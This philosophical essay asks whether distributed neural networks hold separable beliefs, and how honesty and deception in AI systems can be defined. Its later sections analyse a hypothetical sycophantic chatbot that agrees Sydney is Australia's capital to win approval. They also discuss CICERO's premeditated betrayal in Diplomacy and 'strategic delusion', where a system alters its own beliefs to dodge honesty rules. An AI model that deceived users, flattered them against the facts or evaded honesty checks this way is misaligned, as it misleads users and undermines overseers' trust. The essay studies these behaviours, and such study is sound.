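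The philosopher Martin Davies required more than shared predictions, even within one mind. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies held that a real thinker must use a common mechanism for both inferences, which distributed networks seem to lack. Egan replies that common sense requires only that both inferences show mastery of the same concept, however that mastery works. Clark similarly treats having a concept as a collection of skills that need not share a mechanism.

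### How little could count as a belief

William Lycan concedes much more. He thinks beliefs could survive large errors in the commonsense theory because he accepts a causal-historical theory of how words refer. On that theory, "water" refers to the stuff speakers were dealing with when they began to use the word, even though they knew nothing of its chemistry and may have had false ideas about it. Lycan thinks "belief" likewise "points dimly toward a natural kind" that a mature psychology will identify. Its members might have only a few of the properties people now ascribe to beliefs, so on his view even a network whose states are never active separately could assert something contrary to its beliefs.

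Ramsey and colleagues objected that phlogiston would then survive as oxygen. The opposite standard, that a word refers only when nearly all of its users' theory is true, is no better, because a few mistakes about belief would mean that beliefs don't exist. Stich points out that, by the same rule, the things current science describes probably wouldn't exist either, since every theory is likely to contain some errors.

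After withdrawing the phlogiston objection, Stich added that it matters little whether "belief" refers to anything. He argued that our intuitions about reference link words to things through a mixed collection of causal chains. A slightly different collection would link some words to different things, and he saw no reason to prefer ours except that it is the one we have. So "belief" may refer to many things by an equally good standard even if it refers to nothing by ours.

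### Which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion

Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and each belief justifies his conclusion that the butler is lying. In 1991 Clark accepted that, for a true believer, there must be an answer to which belief led to the conclusion, but he denied that this requires separate inner parts. Clark called this position, which Stich sets out, "dog-legged realism" because it has two stages with a bend between them. One first establishes that something is the kind of thing that can have beliefs, which for Clark includes grasping the relevant concepts and having a conscious mental life. Then one works out which beliefs caused an action by asking what would have happened without them.

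Suppose a man sees a car crash and calls emergency services. He would not have called if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have called even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the first belief caused the call and the second did not, no matter how thoroughly his brain mixes the two when storing them.

This works well unless a second sufficient reason is available. The table applies Clark's test to four things that might have happened in Clouseau's case.

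| What happened | Without the train belief | Without the hotel belief |
|---|---|---|
| He reasoned from the train and would not have thought of the hotel | No conclusion | Same conclusion |
| He reasoned from the train, but would otherwise have thought of the hotel | Same conclusion | Same conclusion |
| He reasoned from the hotel, but would otherwise have thought of the train | Same conclusion | Same conclusion |
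| He reasoned from both, and either was enough | Same conclusion | Same conclusion |

Clark's test gives the right answer in the first case. In the other three, it gives the same wrong result, that neither belief was a cause, although at least one was. Stich notes that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

Distributed storage makes Clark's test harder to apply even to the man who calls 999. To judge what he would have done, we have to imagine him without the belief about cats but otherwise much the same. In a network where the same weights store both facts, there may be many ways to remove one, and some would disturb the other. The test therefore works best if beliefs can be removed one at a time, which Ramsey and colleagues say distributed networks do not allow.

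A defender of Clark could look for finer differences in behaviour. Suppose a constable tells Clouseau, just after he reaches his conclusion, that the train is running after all. Clouseau might hesitate before remembering the hotel if he had reasoned from his belief about the train, but carry on without a pause if he had reasoned from his belief about the hotel. An interpretationist can use these differences in disposition without mentioning inner parts. But hesitation is imperfect evidence, since Clouseau might pause because the constable surprised him. An interpretationist could reply that only the whole pattern of such responses determines which belief he used, so if the pattern favours neither, there is no fact about which one it was.

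Bogdan's comparison with money makes this outcome easier to accept. If someone puts a salary and a birthday gift into one bank account and then buys shoes, the money and the purchase are both real, but there may be no fact about which deposit paid for the shoes. A network could likewise hold information and act on it without there being a fact about which item it acted on. Bogdan allows for something like this, and suggests that we can predict David will stay off the hot sand without tracing any particular causal path in his mind.

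Clark later moved in the same direction. In *Associative Engines*, which Stich reviewed in 1994, Clark rejected the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". To exclude the look-up table and the Martian puppet, he required that a believer be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and that it sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich doubted that his cat could meet the first condition, though members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. Under Clark's conditions, the way a distributed network stores information no longer counts against its having beliefs, but any lack of consciousness does.

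### Mismatches and reasons

Some accusations of lying involve only comparing a statement with a belief, such as "The chatbot said the capital was Sydney while believing it was Canberra." Dennett could accept this accusation if ascribing the belief about Canberra made the best sense of the chatbot's behaviour, and Egan could accept it if some inner state, however widely spread, played the role of that belief. Neither requires a separate part that stores the fact about Canberra. The belief doesn't have to have produced the reply, but it must be active when the chatbot replies, because someone can contradict an idle belief without lying, as Henry does while searching the bedroom for his keys.

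Other accusations are about reasons, such as "it said Sydney because it wanted to please the user, not because it believed it". They are like the claim that Alice went to her office to see her assistant and not to send e-mail, and they have the same problem when two reasons are present. Suppose the user says, correctly, that the capital is Canberra, and the model agrees. Its information about Australia and its tendency to agree might each have been enough to produce that reply. If the model also agrees with a user who says Sydney, then the tendency can produce agreement without the information, but we still don't know what produced the first reply.

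The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement, so whether someone has lied can depend on why she spoke. Suppose a shop assistant who privately thinks a coat is ugly tells a customer that it suits him. She may want him to believe it so that he buys the coat, or she may just be making pleasant conversation and not mind what he believes. Only in the first case has she lied by the traditional definition. If she has both wishes, whether she lied depends on whether the wish to convince him was active when she spoke. Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, which makes her statement a lie in every case. A developer who adopts his definition can therefore measure a chatbot's honesty without establishing which of its aims was active, as the traditional definition would require.

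## 1991–2021: replies that distributed networks do have separable states

Some critics instead rejected the argument's third step, the claim that networks with distributed representations lack propositional modularity. They tried to show that a network can have distinct states that are separately active even if it spreads each fact over many shared weights. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner uses "vehicle" for the particular material thing that carries a meaning, such as the ink on paper that carries a printed sentence. In a network, the weights are lasting vehicles and the activations are passing ones, so a critic who finds separate states only among the activations may not have shown that standing beliefs are separate.

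### Facts that share weights

Facts can be spread over several weights and still be separable. If a network used ten weights for the capital of Australia and ten others for the capital of France, an engineer could delete either fact and keep the other. The difficulty begins when both facts use the same weights. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), calls this sharing superposition, meaning that one state of the network represents many contents at once, and treats it as the essence of distribution. Clark's *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) also holds that superposition sets these networks apart. Conventional programs can break a concept into finer features too, so doing that would not by itself make a network a new kind of system.

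Van Gelder returned to the subject in 1991. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he noted that superposition comes in degrees, because two contents may share only some of their resources and a resource may serve few contents or many. Superposition also has limits. A Hopfield network, which completes patterns from fragments, can hold only about 0.18 memories per unit, or about 18 in a network of 100 units.

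### Deleting one fact from four shared weights

A small example shows that superposition is compatible with losing one fact at a time. Suppose a memory has four weights and stores the answers to three questions. Each question has a code of four numbers, called its key:

k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
k₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
k₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

To answer a question, the memory multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds up the results. An answer of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means that the memory stores no answer. To store a fact, we add its key to the weights if the answer is "true" and subtract it if the answer is "false". If the three answers are true, false and true, the weights are k₁ − k₂ + k₃ = (1, 3, −1, 1)/2, and every fact contributes to every weight.

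To delete the second fact, we add k₂ back.

| | Weights | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After | (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 |

All four weights have changed, but the memory has lost only one answer, just as Henry forgot only where the car keys were. The memory's keys don't overlap: multiplying any two of them number by number and adding the results gives 0, so a change along one key doesn't affect the answers to the others. Comparing the weights before and after would reveal no separate part that had held the second fact. Ramsey and colleagues inferred from a similar comparison, between Networks A and B, that no separate state corresponded to the extra proposition. The example shows that this inference is unsafe.

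Their own way of coding statements, however, would not have allowed such a clean deletion. In the 16-digit code that Ramsey and colleagues used, adding "Dogs have fur" to "Cats have paws", digit by digit, gives the same total as adding "Dogs have paws" to "Cats have fur", because both pairs contain dogs, cats, fur and paws once each. A linear readout, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds, must preserve this equality:

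answer(Dogs have fur) + answer(Cats have paws) = answer(Dogs have paws) + answer(Cats have fur)

Any three of these answers determine the fourth, so no change to the weights can alter one and leave the other three unchanged. If a cut-off sorts the scores into "true" and "false", one verdict can flip while the other three stay the same, because their scores can shift without crossing the cut-off. But some combinations of verdicts are still impossible, just as a network without hidden units could not correctly judge both which of dogs and fish have legs and which have fins.

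A local code can have the same constraint. If the 1990 code were replaced with one that had one unit each for dogs, cats, fur and paws, the two pairs of statements would still have equal totals, so the readout still couldn't lose just one fact. The four-weight memory can, even though it is fully distributed. Whether facts are separable therefore depends on how the network codes them, not on whether the code is distributed.

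*Distributed Representations*, a 2023 essay from the AI company Anthropic, draws a related distinction between two ideas that the word "distributed" can cover, composition and superposition. It argues that they differ in how they generalise and in what a linear readout can compute from them, and that a representation using both must trade one off against the other. The 1990 code is compositional because it builds each statement from parts that recur in other statements. These shared parts help a network answer new questions about cats, but they also make its answers depend on one another.

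Network A could partly escape the constraint because its hidden units recode each statement before it reaches the output unit. But it had only four hidden units, so the output unit had just four incoming weights and a bias. By adjusting only those five numbers, an engineer could independently control the output totals for at most five of the 16 statements the network had learned. Changing the earlier weights as well would allow more freedom. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether Network A could have lost one fact while keeping the rest, and the same is true of language models, which have far more units and weights.

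### Beliefs as regions of weight space

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, tried to find beliefs in the weights as a whole, though he had earlier seemed to support the view that networks lack separable beliefs. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He compared the everyday description of thought to classical physics, which is strictly false but still useful. Stich replied in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky's project succeeded, the consequences would be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested.

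In 1995, however, Smolensky defended belief, proposing that believing something is having weights in a certain region of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights. For the four-weight memory, the region for a fact contains every setting that gives a positive answer to that fact's key. The memory's original weights are inside the regions for the first and third facts but outside the region for the second. Being in a region, like having a disposition, lasts as long as a standing belief does, and a network can be in many regions at once.

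Regions also help test whether believers form a kind. Two networks with very different weights can lie in the same region, and sometimes this tells us more than that both give the answer used to define the region. For example, some linear readouts that use the 1990 code accept "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" but reject "Cats have fur". By the equation above, all of these readouts must also accept "Dogs have paws", however much their weights differ. This is a counterexample to the view of Ramsey and colleagues that networks sharing a stored proposition would have nothing in common that supported predictions. However, the prediction depends on the same overlap between codes that prevents a readout from changing one answer alone, so a network that generalises in this way loses some separateness.

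Stich and Ted Warfield defended the 1990 argument against Clark and Smolensky in a joint reply, *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* The difficulty Stich had raised for Clark, about which of two beliefs led Clouseau to his conclusion, also arises for regions. Clouseau's weights lie in the regions for both beliefs whether he is thinking about the butler or eating breakfast, so something in the activations would have to make one belief active and the other inactive.

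### Which stored fact is at work

In 1994, Forster and Saidel challenged the assumption that when the weights encoding one fact are active, everything else those weights encode is active too. They offered a small network as a counterexample.

The four-weight memory can illustrate the same point. Suppose the first fact is that the train is out of service, the third is that the hotel is closed, and Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying whenever the total reaches 1. The memory's weights are k₁ − k₂ + k₃, so we can calculate how much each stored fact adds to the total for a given input.

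| Input | From the train fact | From the hotel fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| k₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| k₁ + k₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The conclusion is the same in every row, but it comes from one fact, the other, or both. In the first two rows, one fact contributes nothing even though all four weights take part in the calculation. The table also separates cases where Clark's test failed. If Clouseau reasoned from the train but would otherwise have reached the same conclusion from the hotel, the contributions show that he used the train. So it can make sense to ask which stored fact a distributed memory used, and in this one the answer depends on the combination of lasting weights and a temporary input.

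Ramsey replied that the causally discrete features of Forster and Saidel's model were not truly distributed, and that its distributed features were not really discrete. One could say something similar about the four-weight memory. If we measure its weights along the directions of the keys instead of one connection at a time, they become 1, −1, 1 and 0, with a separate number for each fact and one spare. Smolensky had shown in 1986 that any purely linear network can be redescribed in this way. On Ramsey's view, the memory might then only look distributed, while actually storing each fact separately. But Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded that a network could do this through a hidden code. If a language model turned out to store facts this way, they would be separate in the sense that matters to the argument, whatever we called the storage.

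The code is again the more serious limit. If a memory simply added up the codes of the statements it had learned, using the 1990 digits, it would have exactly the same weights after storing "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" as after storing "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur". The weights would not determine which two facts it had learned, so Ramsey and colleagues would be right that it makes no sense to ask which of them produced an answer.

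Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a more general version of the reply, which Subotić (2021) describes in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, a Serbian article on folk psychology and present-day connectionism. Horgan and Tienson distinguished three ways a system can possess information. The information can be present as a current pattern of activation, the system can be disposed to produce that pattern, or the information can be built into the weights and shape processing without ever becoming a pattern of its own. They argued that common sense requires only a contrast between active beliefs, which are current patterns, and idle ones, which are dispositions to produce patterns. A network can meet that requirement. If Clouseau's network is in the pattern for the closed line and is only disposed to enter the pattern for the closed hotel, then only his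 belief about the train is active.

Subotić rejects this because she thinks none of a network's stored information is idle when an input arrives, and the answer follows from all of it. She relies on Ramsey's 1992 claim that in a network at rest, the smallest structure that represents anything is the whole network. She argues that Horgan and Tienson have to show that particular items become active and others do not.

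The table for Clouseau shows that all the weights can take part without all the facts doing so. But Subotić's description would fit a memory with heavily overlapping codes. In the memory that adds up the 1990 digits, "Dogs have fur" has eight 1s, and it shares six of them with "Dogs have legs" and four with "Fish have fins". If the memory had stored all three statements and we tested it on "Dogs have fur", the total would be 18, with less than half coming from that statement. All three beliefs would be active, to different degrees. This may be compatible with common sense, since people often say that one reason weighed more with them than another. An accusation of lying would then also become a matter of degree.

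Horgan and Tienson's reply also leaves out the third kind of information, which is stored in the weights and shapes an answer without ever appearing as an activation pattern. Suppose training has made a chatbot agreeable, and this tendency is stored only in its weights. An experimenter who looked only at the patterns active while the chatbot answered "Sydney" would miss one of the main causes of that answer.

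### Comparing networks by their geometry

Ramsey and colleagues had said that the many networks storing "dogs have fur" would share nothing useful. In his answer to Forster and Saidel, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with them on this point, and he revised what the 1990 paper should have said. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) later provided evidence of a shared inner structure.

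Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples through 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units and had between one and ten hidden units. After training, Laakso and Cottrell showed each network all the samples again and recorded the hidden activations. The activations for each sample define a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. For each network, they measured the distances between all 196,251 pairs of points and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. Two networks count as similar if their rankings agree. This method can compare a network with three hidden units to one with ten, even though their units and weights can't be matched up, because both rankings cover the same pairs of samples.

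The rankings agreed closely for all networks with at least three hidden units, even when the networks had received the colours in different forms. The rankings taken from the input units did not agree closely, so the similarity came from training rather than from the inputs. Two networks with unrelated weights can therefore be similar internally.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore denied that this showed any similarity of meaning. They argued that if each hidden unit stands for a feature, an extra unit adds a feature, and "wet and drinkable" does not mean the same as "wet and drinkable and H₂O". Their objection assumes that single units carry the meanings. Laakso and Cottrell's method uses only the points' positions relative to one another, so the number of units matters much less.

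There are better reasons for caution. Michael Dawson and colleagues found in 2000 that networks trained on the same task can develop different arrangements, so the result for colours may not hold generally. A shared arrangement also doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that also compares patterns of distances, can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* complains that researchers have too many competing methods for measuring how alike two networks are, and no agreed answer to what being alike means.

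The similarity matters for the test about kinds if it lets us predict something. If two models arranged true and false statements in similar ways, a lie detector built on one might work on the other. Laakso and Cottrell's result makes this reasonable to try. The result concerns only activations, and it has no bearing on whether a network can lose one fact at a time or on which fact produced an answer.

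### Clusters as vehicles

After a network is trained, the points for different inputs often gather in clusters. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) proposed that these clusters are the vehicles that carry meaning, because the next layer tends to treat nearby points alike whatever the weights are. Each cluster involves the whole hidden layer and need not correspond to any one unit. It represents the property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from inputs in other clusters, and that bears on the network's task.

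One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Its training required it to pick out individual speech sounds, but its hidden activations also fell into two large groups, vowels and consonants. Another example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990 to predict the next word of a text, the task on which developers now train language models. It received words as arbitrary binary codes, but its hidden activations came to separate nouns from verbs, living things from objects, and humans from other animals.

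Shea argues that we need to mention what the clusters represent to explain why networks succeed on new inputs. A new word has a new code, so nothing about the code explains why the network handles it correctly. But if the word names a living thing and falls into the cluster for living things, we can see why the treatment that worked for earlier words works again. The account also allows for error, because a network that puts a consonant in the vowel cluster has misrepresented it.

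Clusters do well on the test about kinds, since networks of different sizes can sort the same inputs into the same clusters. They also partly account for activity, because an input puts the network in one cluster rather than another, which affects what the network does next. But clusters are temporary vehicles, and they have the wrong sort of content for most beliefs. A cluster stands for a feature that many inputs share, such as being a vowel. In Network A, the inputs were whole statements, so a cluster might mark a statement as true, or as being about fish. The belief that dogs have fur concerns a single statement and would have no cluster of its own. Shea's proposal therefore suits the search for a general mark of truth better than the search for separate stored facts.

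It also takes its meanings from the network's outputs, and the modeller chose what those outputs mean. NETtalk's designers decided that a certain unit stood for a certain sound. Developers who train a language model to predict text decide only which word should come next, and that word may be part of a lie, a joke or a mistake. To say that one of the model's clusters represents truth, we would need to show that tracking truth helps the model predict text.

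### Whether calling a state a representation explains anything

The 1990 paper had accepted that Network A stored the information that dogs have fur, and denied only that it stored this information separately. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey raised a more basic doubt by asking what entitles us to say that a network's inner states represent anything. His "job description challenge" requires a theory that calls a state a representation to show that the state functions as one and not merely as a cause.

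Ramsey argued that many states do not qualify as representations. A unit that reliably becomes active when the input contains a vowel, and then influences the output, may be only a link in a causal chain. The firing pin of a gun also responds reliably to the pull of the trigger and causes something else to happen, but saying that it represents the trigger explains nothing more. He did not think the weights qualified either, because to say that they hold tacit knowledge is only to say that the network is disposed to respond in certain ways. He was readier to accept states that a system uses as a map or model, where parts of the model stand for parts of the world and the system relies on the match between them.

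This bears on the requirement that beliefs have meaning, which the other replies mostly take for granted. A network could pass all three tests, with states that it can lose individually, share with other networks and use one at a time, and those states might still be like firing pins, which respond reliably to something without representing it. Shea's answer is that the property a cluster represents explains why the network succeeds with new inputs. A sceptic could respond that reliable detection of vowels explains this success just as well, without anything standing for a vowel. The geometry that Laakso and Cottrell measured looks more like a map, but Ramsey's standard would require showing that the network uses the distances, not just that an observer can find them.

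The difference matters when the state is a signal for truth. A smoke alarm has an internal state that correlates with smoke, but it isn't lying if someone rewires its speaker to announce "no fire". For an internal signal to make a model's false statement a lie, the model would have to use that signal to judge whether the statement is true.

### Subotić on newer networks

Subotić asked in 2021 whether three decades of progress in neural networks had affected the argument. Unlike Network A, the recurrent networks that became common in the 1990s feed their hidden activations back in at the next step, which gives them a short memory. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, hold information for much longer. They contain memory cells with gates that control what each cell takes in, outputs and forgets.

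Subotić discusses two systems built on LSTMs. For the first, Tsung-Hsien Wen and Steve Young trained a network to produce replies in dialogues about finding a restaurant or hotel and buying a laptop or television. Raters found its replies more informative and natural than those of rival systems. The second system classified people's mental states from recordings of electrical activity in the brain, with 97.5% accuracy. Subotić points out that the researchers did not need to mention beliefs or desires to describe how either network works. She adds that one cannot pick out a particular pattern or speak of functional discreteness in networks with so many layers and so much data.

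This is weak evidence for the third step. Wen and Young wanted good dialogue, and an engineer can build a dialogue system without checking whether it has separable states. A network's size makes such states harder to find, but it also gives the network more room to store facts separately. The design of the LSTM is even evidence against that step, because each memory cell has its own setting for how much to forget, so the network can clear one cell and preserve the rest. A cell need not hold a whole proposition, and the cells store information about the current input, not facts learned in training. Still, they let the network lose one item at a time, which Network A had no special mechanism for doing.

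Subotić's "eliminativism of limited scope" removes beliefs from connectionist science but leaves them to historians and other students of human affairs as a useful way of speaking. Cato the Elder ended his speeches in the Roman Senate by calling for the destruction of Carthage, and a historian can tell us more about this by explaining what Cato wanted than by describing the networks in his brain. Subotić thinks that describing AI in human terms can similarly help lay people follow what it does, although such descriptions are imprecise and inaccurate. On this view, it might be helpful to tell a user who has received a false answer that "the model lied", but the phrase would have no place in a scientific comparison of how honest two models are.

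## How AI honesty has been defined, with and without the speaker's beliefs

In the replies so far, critics accept the argument's first step, that a speaker's honesty depends on what it believes, but dispute what belief requires. If honesty doesn't depend on belief, a developer could measure honesty without settling that dispute. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions of deception and truthfulness that don't refer to the speaker's beliefs. Others have kept belief in their definitions but defined it by how a system would act, or by the probabilities it assigns.

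The following case shows how these definitions differ. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". In a separate conversation, another user says that the capital is Sydney, and the same chatbot agrees. The second user gives the reply a thumbs-up and writes "Sydney" in a quiz. The developer had trained the chatbot to produce replies that people rate highly.

### Signals that benefit the sender

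Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another kind of firefly and eat the males that come to them. This looks like deception, although fireflies presumably have no intentions about what other fireflies believe. Many biologists therefore define deception by its benefit to the deceiver rather than by the deceiver's intention. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that benefit, like intention, can distinguish deception from accidentally misleading signals, because evolution or learning reinforces signals that benefit the sender by misleading others.

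The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this idea a mathematical form in 2010. In Skyrms's games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who cannot observe the state, then chooses an action that affects them both. A signal carries information about a state if it changes that state's probability. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write the measure as

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q))

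where m is the signal and q is the state. Suppose the second user gave Canberra a probability of 40% before the chatbot's reply and 10% afterwards. The reply's information about the true state is log₂(0.1/0.4) = −2 bits, and the minus sign means that it pushed the user away from the truth. For Skyrms, such a signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". The chatbot gets its thumbs-up and the user loses a point in the quiz, so if this happens regularly, it is deception. The chatbot needs no beliefs for this. Skyrms wanted the theory to cover even bacteria, so the probabilities need not be anyone's beliefs either.

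The result depends on what receivers have learned to expect. Suppose a chatbot agrees with every user who is right and half of those who are wrong, and users know this. If a user holds a false opinion and gives it a 1/2 probability of being true, the chatbot's agreement raises that probability to 2/3. If the chatbot agreed with everybody, its agreement would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 1/2. By this measure, a chatbot could stop deceiving its users by agreeing with all of them, as long as they knew it did.

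Fallis and Lewis accept a similar conclusion about the fireflies. Once males have adapted to the mimics, a flash means that either a mate or a mimic is nearby. This is true, so the mimic is sneaky but not deceptive. Fallis and Lewis's *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a different account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the male.

Fallis and Lewis also argue that Skyrms's definition is too broad. Suppose a performer hides a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over one cup and finds nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the others rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms would count the player as misled because the probability rose for a cup that is empty, although the player has only learned something true. They would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

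Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit, which is by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth. In one of their games, the sender gets 0 if the receiver knows the truth, 4 after a misleading signal and 12 after a signal that reveals nothing. The misleading signal passes Skyrms's test because 4 is more than 0, but a sender that learned from its payoffs would stop using it because the uninformative signal gets it more. Similarly, if users would rate a polite correction more highly than agreement, the chatbot's "Sydney" might be a leftover that further training would remove.

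Artiga and Paternotte drop the benefit requirement, since people tell white lies that help the listener and leave the speaker worse off. They count a state as deceptive if it has the "function of causing a misinformative state" and does cause one. By a thing's function, they mean the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and the noise they make is a side effect. Whether the chatbot has deceived anyone therefore depends on its training. It has if training favoured certain replies because they convinced people that a wrong answer was right. If training favoured agreement because people enjoy it, then the function is to please people and their false beliefs are a side effect, so the chatbot has not deceived them.

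Defining deception by its effects can also give the wrong result when no one is exploited. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that theories like Skyrms's count some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) applied to language models a definition of deception adapted from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal communication. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that "benefits the signaler" and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. Kenton and colleagues added that silence can count as a signal, because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. They argued that benefit is easier to assess in AI than in animals, because developers choose the reward they train a system to obtain.

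By this definition, the chatbot's answer "Sydney" is deceptive. It would be equally deceptive from a chatbot that had never encountered the right answer, as long as users rewarded the answer "Sydney". A false statement that brought no reward would count only as an error, even if the chatbot had the right answer stored.

### Standards for statements

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed judging an AI system by whether its statements are true. They separate three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S:

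- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful. A system that says and believes nothing has all three properties, so a useful standard must also require systems to answer questions. A system that makes statements but has no beliefs is never honest by this definition, just as it would always be lying under Sorensen's.

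No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose a rule against negligent ones. A falsehood is negligent if it was "unacceptably likely to be false" and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The answer "Sydney" breaks the rule because the same chatbot answered correctly when nobody pressed it. That correct answer matters here only as evidence of what an AI system can feasibly recognise. The rule applies whether or not the chatbot believed "Sydney" was correct.

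They also redefine an AI "lie" as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no pressure towards truth. To apply this more precisely, they suggest imagining many slightly different situations and asking whether the statement would change with the speaker's benefit or with the facts. If the chatbot would repeat the user's opinion whatever the facts were, its reply depends on the benefit, and "Sydney" is a lie. But when a user has no opinion, the chatbot's answer depends on the facts. If those situations are similar enough to include, its statements depend on both, and the verdict is less clear.

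Evans and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on honesty alone, one of which is close to the 1990 argument. If the law required only honesty, a developer who wanted a system that could lie freely might build one that is very hard to interpret, perhaps one to which the concept of belief hardly applies. The developer could then use distributed storage to evade the law. Another reason is that future AI services may combine many systems with no clear boundaries between them. When a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false, we might say that the company has lied although she has not. Similarly, a network of AI systems could produce a falsehood without any part of the network contradicting its own beliefs.

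They also worry about "strategic delusion", in which a system that gains from saying something false satisfies an honesty rule by coming to believe it. Training that rewards both honesty and the false statement might produce this without anyone intending it, and a system might even change its own beliefs as needed to match its false statements. Functional discreteness, which would make honesty easier to describe, would also make this evasion easier, because the system could change one belief and keep the rest. If the chatbot had to change its beliefs about Australian geography in general in order to believe "Sydney", it would become less accurate on other questions, and testers would have more chances to notice.

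### False beliefs in the audience

Park and colleagues' 2023 definition of deception requires only "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" for the sake of something other than truth. The chatbot's user already believed that the capital was Sydney, so the chatbot at most strengthened that false belief. Park and colleagues still list sycophancy as an example of deception. Under their definition, a habit of agreeing with mistaken users would count as deception, though a single reply would not.

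One of their main examples is CICERO, a system Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO had not simply changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the betrayal. They need this argument only to show premeditation, which depends on what CICERO was already planning when it made the promise. Their definition doesn't require it, because England acquired a false belief either way.

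In an appendix they argue, much as Dennett would, that AI systems may have beliefs and goals, because these may best explain when a model answers honestly and when it doesn't. But they want their definition to work even if this is wrong. They answer the objection that language models only play roles by arguing that a model can learn to play a deceptive role, and that people would still need to watch for it.

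Their definition still requires the audience to have beliefs. Only an eliminativist would object to this when the audience is human, but it is more of a problem when the audience is another AI system. If one company's chatbot gives another company's purchasing agent a false delivery date, the definition requires us to ask whether the agent believes it, and the 1990 argument applies to the agent as much as to the chatbot. Skyrms's definition avoids this problem because it refers only to the probabilities of states.

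### Belief as a way of responding

Also in 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in a way that does refer to the speaker's beliefs, but tried to define belief itself by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions. An agent believes a proposition φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true; and
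2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

An agent S deceives an agent T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ; and
3. S does not believe φ.

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it chooses an action in order to bring that outcome about. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to choose a different action.

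They illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but its opponent does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

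Suppose the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, as a strong one does. The opponent sees every signaller defend and does best by not attacking, because nine in ten are strong. When the signaller is in fact weak, the opponent falsely believes it is strong. The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent the attack. If it knew no attack would come, it would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2.

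The signaller would defend whatever it observed about itself, so by this test it does not believe that it is strong, and it meets all the conditions for deception. But the test also implies that it doesn't believe it is weak, even though it has observed that it is. This is because the test leaves out information that makes no difference to what the agent does. That may be an advantage in an account of lying, since Henry's idle belief about his car keys doesn't make him a liar.

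We could apply the test to the chatbot by repeating the second conversation with a page added from a reliable atlas that names Canberra as the capital. If the chatbot now says "Canberra", its reply depended on the facts it had observed, so it believed its original answer, "Sydney", perhaps because the user had persuaded it. If it still says "Sydney", it did not believe that answer. Whether it deceived the user then depends on its intention, so we would have to find out whether it would have said "Canberra" to a user who was going to give a thumbs-up whatever it said.

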